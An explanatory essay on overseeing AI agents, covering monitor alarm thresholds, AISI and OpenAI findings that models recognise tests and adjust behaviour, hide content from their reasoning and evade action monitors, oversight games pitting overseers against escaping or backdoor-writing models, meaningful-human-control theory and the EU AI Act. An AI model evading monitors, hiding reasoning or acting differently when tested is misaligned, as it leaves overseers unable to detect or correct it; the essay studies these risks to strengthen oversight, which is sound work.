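A person who spent three minutes on each of the 10,089 alarms would need 63 eight-hour days to read them. About one alarm in 112 would be real. In the visual search experiment described earlier, people missed 30 per cent of targets that were about this rare. If the person reading the alarms missed the same share of real ones, the monitor and the person together would stop 63 per cent of harmful actions. If the person caught only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the combined figure would be 12 per cent. But neither experiment tested people reading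 a monitor's alarms, and a clear explanation with each alarm might help them catch more.

The firm could let the monitor block flagged actions automatically. Nobody would have to read alarms, but if an agent took 200 actions a day, the monitor would block about two harmless ones.

A second monitor could also check the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, which a person could read in a little over a day. That independence is hard to achieve, though, especially if both monitors run on similar models. If the second monitor also wrongly flagged half of the first one's false alarms, the person would still get about 62 false alarms for each true one.

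### Who sets the threshold

Whoever runs a monitor can reduce false alarms by making it flag only the most suspicious actions. The table keeps the monitor's sensitivity the same (a d′ of 3.6, in the terms of signal detection theory) and changes only the threshold:

| Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions caught | Alarms per million actions | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
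| 1% | 90% | 10,089 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 1,070 | 14 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 146 | 2 |

The monitor in the bottom row raises few enough alarms for one person to review each day, but it misses more than half of the harmful actions. Someone who sees only the alarms might think it is the best of the three, because such a large share of them are real.

A user who relies on a monitor needs to trust the agent less, but has to trust the monitor and the people who chose its threshold, whose interests may differ from the user's. Suppose each alarm costs €1.50 in staff time to read, and the reader recognises every true one. Moving from the top row to the middle row saves a company about €13,500 per million actions but lets about 20 more harmful actions through, so the company saves roughly €670 for each additional one missed. If a harmful action costs the company €300 and its customer another €2,000, the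 change benefits the company at the customer's expense.

The number of alerts also means little unless the reader knows the threshold. When UK AISI used a monitor to count how often AI models cheated in its tests, the researchers adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating they had found by hand. They described the resulting counts as lower bounds. OpenAI's report of no alerts at the highest level likewise depends on how the company defined that level.

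Users also have to trust that the monitor reviews the agent at all. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two outsiders, Rein and Kaufman, spent three weeks inside OpenAI, partly to estimate what share of its agents' activity the company monitored.

### Methods that work for now

In May 2026, UK AISI published an assessment of how long these methods will keep working, based on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities, a literature review, and its own analysis. It concluded that existing techniques "largely work well for today's AI systems". But they depend on properties that later systems may not have. Today's models reason in text that people can read, have only a limited ability to game tests, and represent information internally in ways that researchers can partly interpret.

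The report identifies more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. In one that is already visible, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Switching to models that reason in hidden internal states instead of text would severely weaken present monitoring. Agents also store their memory notes in text now, but could later store them as strings of numbers that nobody can read. AISI warned that developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing.

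The experts disagreed about several things:

- Some expected hidden reasoning to replace written reasoning, and others didn't. If it does, monitors lose one of their best sources of evidence.
- They disputed whether it is enough to watch an agent's actions and block or reverse the suspicious ones. If it isn't, developers need strong evidence before release that the model itself is trustworthy.
- They also disputed how much developers can learn from a honeypot, a staged situation that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. A model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would elsewhere.
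- Developers can train models to be honest or to make their reasoning clear, but the experts differed on whether such training would carry over to real use.

The dispute about actions probably matters most for everyday assistants. A monitor that can block payments may not need to identify the agent's reasons for making them, as long as it can tell bad payments from good ones.

Taylor's summary gives how likely the researchers think the most serious problems are to arise before AI fully automates AI research, with "likely" meaning a 55 to 75 per cent chance. These estimates don't cover systems far more capable than people. Speaking only for himself, Taylor called present oversight "Not great, not terrible" and suggested that researchers might be "playing on easy-mode today".

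### What changed by December

In July 2025, before AISI's interviews, about 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, called the ability to monitor models' written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity, the technology news site TNW (2026) reports. It is fragile because it depends on a model needing to write down its steps to solve a hard problem and being unable to choose freely what those steps reveal. Researchers can test these conditions by checking how hard a problem the model can solve without writing, and how well it follows an instruction to leave something out of its reasoning.

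*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests AISI ran on models before their release. AISI found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In a simulated test, they évaded monitoring of their actions alone more often than earlier models had, which weakens the case that such monitoring will be enough.

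The change in unwritten reasoning also surprised forecasters. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this model's time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, its authors had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

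AISI's tests show what models can do when told to, but AISI gave no figures on how often they leave things out in ordinary use. In the simulated test, the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 came from a version without its usual safeguards and exclude the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to take part. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

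OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the trend to ordinary ways of improving models. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI's researchers call their measures of these abilities imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

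The same researchers describe monitorability as "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases, its structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI's chief scientist had already written in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing" (Pachocki, 2026, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, some reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately made the model's reasoning less visible to improve its performance. OpenAI told Axios that the model does write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this wasn't intentional.

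### A weaker overseer and a stronger system

If agents improve faster than their monitors, the monitors will be the weaker side. Much research on scalable oversight proposes ways to help a weaker judge, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) instead studies how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) distinguishes this question from the design of any one method.

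They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Each has an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 per cent chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9 per cent.

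These ratings measure skill at one game, which can differ from general ability. In the model, skill stays flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, then levels off when extra ability no longer helps. Engels and colleagues tested this with a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever says "21" wins. Once a system has found the winning strategy, extra ability doesn't improve its play.

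They then had language models play four games that resemble oversight. They measured the models' general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

| Game | The overseer's task | As general ability rises | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | Both sides improve, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
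| Debate | Pick the correct side of an argument | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden harmful feature in a program | Both sides improve, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The overseer improves, the AI hardly at all | 9.4% |

The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The table's description of the Backdoor Code attackers is also a little unfair, because more capable models were better at writing a harmful feature that worked but no better at hiding it from the overseer.

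The percentages apply to an overseer that already gets help. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Each step is easier than a single large one, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose an overseer would lead an opponent of equal general ability by 200 points, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill. A system with 500 points more general ability would then lead the overseer by 300, and direct oversight would work 15 per cent of the time. If the overseer instead oversees a model midway between them in ability, and that model oversees the system, the stronger side leads by only 50 points at each step. Each step works 43 per cent of the time, and both work 18 per cent of the time. With two evenly spaced models in between, each of the three steps works 55 per cent of the time,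 but all three work only 16 per cent of the time, so two steps are best. If the system being overseen would lead even at equal general ability, adding steps appears not to help.

Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight task should favour the overseer from the start, and that extra ability should help the overseer more than the system it oversees. A permission prompt follows the same principle if a person can check its evidence in seconds.

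The percentages in the table don't estimate how often today's monitors fail. The games are simple, and the models played the Houdini because they were instructed to, not because they had hostile aims. Engels and colleagues also assume that skill keeps rising along the straight lines they fitted, and that failure at one step doesn't affect the next. Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of ability, since people may vote for an answer because they like its style. The general pattern carries over better, with success usually falling as the gap grows and varying greatly with the kind of task.

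They also calculate how small risks add up when people repeat them. If each round of nested oversight has a probability p of failing for good, and a new round happens every τ months, the chance of having kept control falls to one half after

τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)

months. With one round a month and a 1 per cent risk in each, that takes nearly six years. With a 10 per cent risk, it takes less than seven months. Running the rounds half as often would double either period.

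## What a person needs in order to be in control

Monitors and filters can select which of an agent's actions reach a person, but the person must still be able to respond usefully. Meaningful control is oversight in which a person can understand, change and answer for what the system does. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about what this takes, and their answers are easiest to compare on a single case.

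Suppose a couple, Marta and Jonas, let an AI agent manage their household's money. It pays the bills from a joint account, moves what is left into savings and clears old statements out of a shared folder. In March their roofer emails an invoice for €4,000. The next day a fraudster who has broken into the roofer's email sends a "corrected" version, identical except for the bank details, which are for an account the fraudster has opened under a name similar to the roofer's. The agent pays the second invoice. Was anyone in control of that payment?

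### Responding to the right reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts with autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep meaningful control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Having a person present is not enough for meaningful control, because someone whose whole job is to push a button when a light goes on has too little information and too few options.

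Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to strong reasons for or against it, and if that process is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which its users and makers act, which gives them two conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

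Tracking means that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on them. The test, borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, asks what would have happened if things had been different:

- If the invoice were forged, the agent would not pay it.
- If the invoice were genuine, the agent would pay it.

A good record can't show that an agent passes this test, because the agent may be responding to something that merely tends to accompany genuine invoices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was relying on snow in the background. An agent that trusts any invoice with the right logo and job description has the same fault, and could accept a good forgery even if it had judged all the couple's previous invoices correctly.

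The account requires the system to track human reasons but doesn't specify whose. Marta may want to pay off the mortgage early while Jonas wants to keep cash in the bank. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the weapon under meaningful human control and the commander guilty. By the same logic, an agent that steers the couple towards an expensive insurer because its maker earns a commission could be under human control, though not the couple's. Anyone who applies the account to a consumer product therefore has to specify whose control they mean.

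The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Suppose the agent's developer knows that it doesn't verify bank details but assumes that customers do. Marta and Jonas know that they are responsible for their own payments but assume that the agent verifies the details. Nobody understands both, so there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

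The understanding can come well before the action. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Likewise, Marta and Jonas could be in control of a payment that neither previewed if they had found out in January what the agent checks and set its limits accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make this kind of checking possible.

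People can also gain control by changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could stay under control if it had a separate lane. Similarly, if the agent paid small bills from a separate account with €500 in it, it couldn't lose €4,000.

Under this account, users have less to do than if they had to approve every action, which is an advantage because people review approval requests poorly. But someone has to find out how the agent would behave in situations it hasn't met yet. Its developer could test this by sending it forged invoices, but the test works only if the agent doesn't recognise the invoices as a test.

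### Four conditions for an overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead of the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | What it means | What it would take to stop the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
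| Causal power | The person can change what the system does, or its effects | Marta can block the payment before the money leaves |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, the options and their consequences | She can see that the bank details differ from those on the roofer's earlier invoice |
| Self-control | The person can decide what to do and then do it | She is awake and able to concentrate |
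| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | She would rather check than clear the prompt from her screen |

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. They therefore sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. If the bank has already sent the money when Marta presses "refuse", she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. If the prompt reads "Pay roofer €4,000?", she can stop the payment but has no reason to. Jonas may have all the facts but want the roof finished before it rains. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever reviews an agent's work should not benefit from approving it. That is hard to arrange at home, where the overseer is usually also the customer.

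Holding overseers accountable may make them more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report each time they override a system may stop overriding it.

All four conditions are matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't say how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for certifying that it works.

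The two accounts differ most when nobody is watching. Suppose a better agent compares an invoice's bank details with those on earlier invoices and holds the forged one while Marta and Jonas are asleep. Its developer understands this check and accepts responsibility for it. The system seems to be under meaningful control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, although Marta and Jonas are not effective overseers at that moment. Now suppose the agent would pay anything, but Marta phones the roofer before every large payment. She is an effective overseer of an agent that tracks none of her reasons, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that her phone call is part of the system. Under both accounts, nobody was in control of the original payment, because the agent couldn't recognise the forgery and the couple didn't know it couldn't.

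People's sense of their own responsibility seems to depend on some of the same conditions. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and felt they had contributed less to a drone crash. These feelings may not match the facts, but a person who feels that a prompt offers no real choice probably has less reason to read it carefully.

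Fitting intentions are the hardest of the four to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill will, but suggests that making oversight work more satisfying could make good intentions more likely. Chiatti and colleagues propose studying what overseers do by recording what they hand over, how they check it afterwards and when they take back control. They haven't yet tried the method. In Marta and Jonas's case, such a record might show that nobody had opened an invoice since January.

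### Wiener, Samuel and the time to intervene

Neither account treats time as a separate condition. Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure can undermine the other conditions, for example when an override is available for only a split second. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave time a central place decades earlier.

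In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But this may take them much longer than the machine takes to finish its task, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before stopping the car. Their criticism may therefore be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

Wiener didn't write his argument as a formula, but it amounts to this:

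time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible.

A stop button shortens only one of the three times on the left. Wiener compared people who lack information about a machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't feel where their limbs are.

A person can lose control of even a slow machine by noticing a problem too late. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Stopping the machines might take only a minute, but the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

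Wiener argued that when people can't intervene in time, they should make sure beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one they really want. He gave the example of the monkey's paw, a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Similarly, a couple who tell an agent to find the highest return on their savings might find the money locked away for ten years.

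Wiener argued that machines could surpass their makers, citing among other evidence checkers programs that learned to beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous program of this kind, rejected the conclusion in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from rules the programmer specified.

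Samuel hadn't changed his mind two decades later. In drafts of a commentary on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called Wiener's fears largely unjustified, but he conceded that computers had exceeded the limits Wiener once expected.

Samuel's reply doesn't answer the point about time. The bottle factory has no will of its own and does exactly what its owner specified, but the owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel's claim that a machine puts out only what people put in also fits a checkers program better than a modern language model, which learns most of its behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. But Samuel was right to object to blaming computers for human failings. Someone decided to connect the agent to the joint account, and the tracing condition is meant to identify that person.

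### A bank transfer, a deletion and a halt order

Under EU rules, an instant transfer in euros must arrive within ten seconds, and a fraudster can then quickly move the money to another account. The bank may recover some of it later, but the couple can't rely on that. If Marta sees the notification after three hours, takes ten minutes to phone the roofer and needs 20 seconds to stop the agent, she will be more than three hours too late.

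If the agent had instead deleted a folder of tax documents that stayed in a recycle bin for 30 days, Marta would still have almost a month to restore it after the same three hours. She is equally attentive in both cases, but she can control only the deletion.

It is often easier to delay the harm than to speed up the person. Suppose the agent waits before it sends money to any new account, and Marta looks at her pending payments at random times, six hours apart on average. The chance that she looks within T hours is

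1 − e^(−T/6).

She has a 28 per cent chance of looking during a two-hour wait and a 98 per cent chance during a 24-hour wait. If she recognises a forged invoice 60 per cent of the time when she looks, the 24-hour wait stops about 59 per cent of forgeries. A week's wait would raise that only to 60 per cent, so after the first day better information would help her more than extra time. The wait also has a cost, such as a late fee on a bill due today, which is a reason to limit it to new recipients.

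OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research infrastructure. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and OpenAI designed it to stop the output even if Control Room itself fails.

Those 35 seconds cover only the halt itself. According to SmarterX, a site that covers AI in business, OpenAI was aiming in August 2026 to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and its expanded monitoring would use roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models being watched. If an alert took the full 30 minutes and a person then needed five minutes to decide, the whole process would take about 35 and a half minutes, with the halt making up less than 2 per cent of it. An agent that acted every two seconds could take more than 1,000 actions in that time, about 17 of them after the halt order.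 OpenAI may have become faster since August, and automatic safeguards could act sooner than a person.

Whether half an hour is short enough depends on what the model can do in that time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company also runs its frontier training without live internet access. A contained model can do little lasting damage outside the company in 35 minutes, but if it got out, it could send out a confidential file in seconds.

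### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned several of these conditions into legal duties. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. The companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

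As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

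Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law thus places the main duties on organisations rather than on individual reviewers.

Sterz and colleagues found most of their own conditions in a nearly final text of the Act. The rights to override and stop a system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Intentions hardly appear, though heavy fines give companies a motive to comply.

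They also criticised the list as uneven. It is specific about a stop button but vague about what counts as understanding a system, and it singles out automation bias when exhaustion and many other biases matter too. It also covers a system's output but not its input. In the forged invoice example, the €4,000 payment to a roofer looked normal, and only the invoice, the system's input, could have revealed the fraud.

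The list sets no time limit either. A stop button that takes an hour to work might satisfy the list's wording, though a court could still find the oversight ineffective. Technical standards could specify how quickly each kind of system must stop.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties and says the delay gives the EU time to prepare standards, guidelines and national authorities.

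Even then, Article 14 may do little for Marta and Jonas. It will cover a bank's system that scores them for a loan, but an agent that pays their bills doesn't obviously fall into any high-risk category.

### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The rules can then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can present a poor algorithm as safe by adding a human reviewer. When the algorithm does harm, the blame tends to fall on the reviewer instead of the officials who adopted it or the company that sold it.

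The low catch rates in tests of permission prompts support Green's claim about what people can do, and Sterz and colleagues' conditions support his claim about blame. If the prompt showed Marta only a name and an amount, she lacked the knowledge that moral responsibility requires. A company that answered her complaint with "you approved it" would be blaming her for approving something she didn't have the information to judge.

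Sterz and colleagues still think it is too early to give up on human oversight. They cite studies in which people caught automated errors, and they describe the overall evidence as mixed. Reviewers' performance varies a great deal with the task and with what the prompt shows, so Green's evidence is stronger against requiring oversight without testing it than against oversight in general.

His alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, is consistent with that. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification won approval. This would move most of the burden from a reviewer who has seconds to decide to an institution that can take months.

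Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is the kind of evidence Green asks for, but it came long after users had started approving prompts. His proposal is also harder to apply to consumer products, since no public body decides whether a couple may use an agent. A regulator could still require the seller to use forged invoices to test the agent and its prompts on ordinary customers, and to publish how many of the invoices got through.

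### The case against full autonomy

If people can't oversee agents well, developers could limit what agents can do. Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli (2025) argued for such a limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They defined a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without constraints set by its user. They argued that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control, and favoured agents that remain partly under human control.

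In their later paper on oversight, Mitchell and colleagues explain why testing an agent before release can't replace supervising it. Developers build agents to handle varied tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every series of actions an agent might take. Most companies also can't afford to test long series of actions thoroughly.

One reply is that a ban on full autonomy would miss much of the danger. An agent with a spending cap and a list of forbidden actions isn't fully autonomous by this definition. The agent that lost €4,000 by paying the forged invoice wasn't either, and it was doing an ordinary task. But it doesn't follow that removing the remaining constraints would be safe.

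A stronger reply is that people are sometimes too slow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe systems that steer aircraft away from collisions. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, though they can override it. If a pilot had to approve each manoeuvre first, the aircraft might crash before the pilot responded. Partly for this reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open the possibility that highly autonomous systems, even weapons, could remain under meaningful control if the technology and the institutions around it improved and people used them only for suitable operations.

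This reply works best for narrow systems. Engineers can test a collision-avoidance system extensively on the one job it does, but an agent with access to a family's email, bank account and files can fail in far more ways.

Mitchell and colleagues add that even a well-aligned agent will sometimes fail, partly because the people it serves want different things. If Marta wants to pay off the mortgage and Jonas wants to keep the cash, obedience alone does not settle whose wish the agent should follow.

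The case against autonomy is therefore strongest for general-purpose agents that can take irreversible actions, and weakest for fast, narrow systems that engineers have tested thoroughly. It doesn't settle how much a person contributes when a system does most of the work and the person makes the final decision, a question that is most serious in military targeting.

### The strike on a school in Minab

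To explain tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagined a military system that would tell its user there were children at a target if and only if there were. Eight years later, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

The strike took place during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

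Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders can't establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, or how long that person had to decide. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 40 teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent almost an hour on a target.

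The press accounts and Palantir's denial could both be true, since software can work as designed while people rely on it too much. Using old intelligence would be a failure of tracking with or without AI, because old images can't show whether a school has since filled with children. If officers did ignore warnings, the people who knew of the danger didn't make the decision, so different people held the knowledge and the power that Sterz and colleagues require an effective overseer to have.

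A slower pace might have helped someone connect the two, but only if they used the extra time to get new information. Studying the same outdated images for an hour would not have made an officer more likely to see the children.

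## Oversight when the speed of AI progress is hard to predict

People's knowledge of an AI system also goes out of date. A user can spend months learning what an agent does well and where it fails before its developer replaces the underlying model. Regulators face the same problem over a longer period, because a safety rule can take years to come into force. How far ahead anyone has to plan depends on how fast AI improves, which well-informed people have recently misjudged badly.

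### Task length in human time

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. AI agents usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon indicates how difficult a task the system can complete, not how long it can work alone.

METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Contractors with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

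ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t).

The number a is higher for more capable systems, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). With t in minutes, a = 7 and b = 1, the horizon is 128 minutes. A system with these values would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 49 minutes, but 27 per cent of those that take just over four hours.

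These are averages, and individual tasks can differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only the horizon can't tell which group a new task belongs to.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating websites and desktop software were 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was growing more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. An agent that books hotels has to operate websites, so a horizon measured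 on programming tasks would have greatly overstated what it could do.

### One year ahead

Kwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR repeated the analysis with more tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The doubling time since 2019 was similar, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this apparent acceleration came from the new tasks, since the old tasks had given doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods.

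The choice between these trends makes a large difference to a plan. Suppose a firm wrote its rules for AI agents in January 2026, when the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of just over five hours. The table compares the seven-month trend with a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is midway between METR's estimates since 2023 and since 2024:

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
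|---|---|---|
| Growth in a year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Horizon after a year | 17 hours | 53 hours |

A manager who reviews an agent's work after each task would have to check about two days' worth at a time under the slower trend and more than a week's worth under the faster one.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, started from the long-run trend, allowed for some acceleration and forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the same period, with a likely range of 15 to 40. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Cotra published in March, calls the January forecast much too conservative and raises the guess to more than 100 hours.

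The new guess is hard to check because METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, so the tests were of little use for distinguishing it from a stronger model.

Forecasts that allow for further acceleration are even more uncertain. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses a model in which each doubling can come faster than the one before. METR pointed out in January 2026 that the model's results are highly sensitive to how much faster each doubling comes, and that there is little data on this.

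### Work that a program can't score

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker at work that required judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

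A likely reason is that developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder, since nobody may know for years whether it was good. But models are also improving at judgment. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

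In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark trends are a poor guide to how well AI does real work. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published on how well AI handles their own staff's tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons (the length of task a model can handle) estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's models could handle staff tasks of up to about 12 minutes at that rate.

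The gap is large, but it partly reflects what employees ask for, since some requests may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. The figures don't cover Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

The AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, has been criticised as a result for being both too fast and too slow. Naam calculates that it implies horizons more than 110 times as long as the two companies observed. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that AI is speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Forecasters can therefore be both too optimistic about everyday work and too cautious about research.

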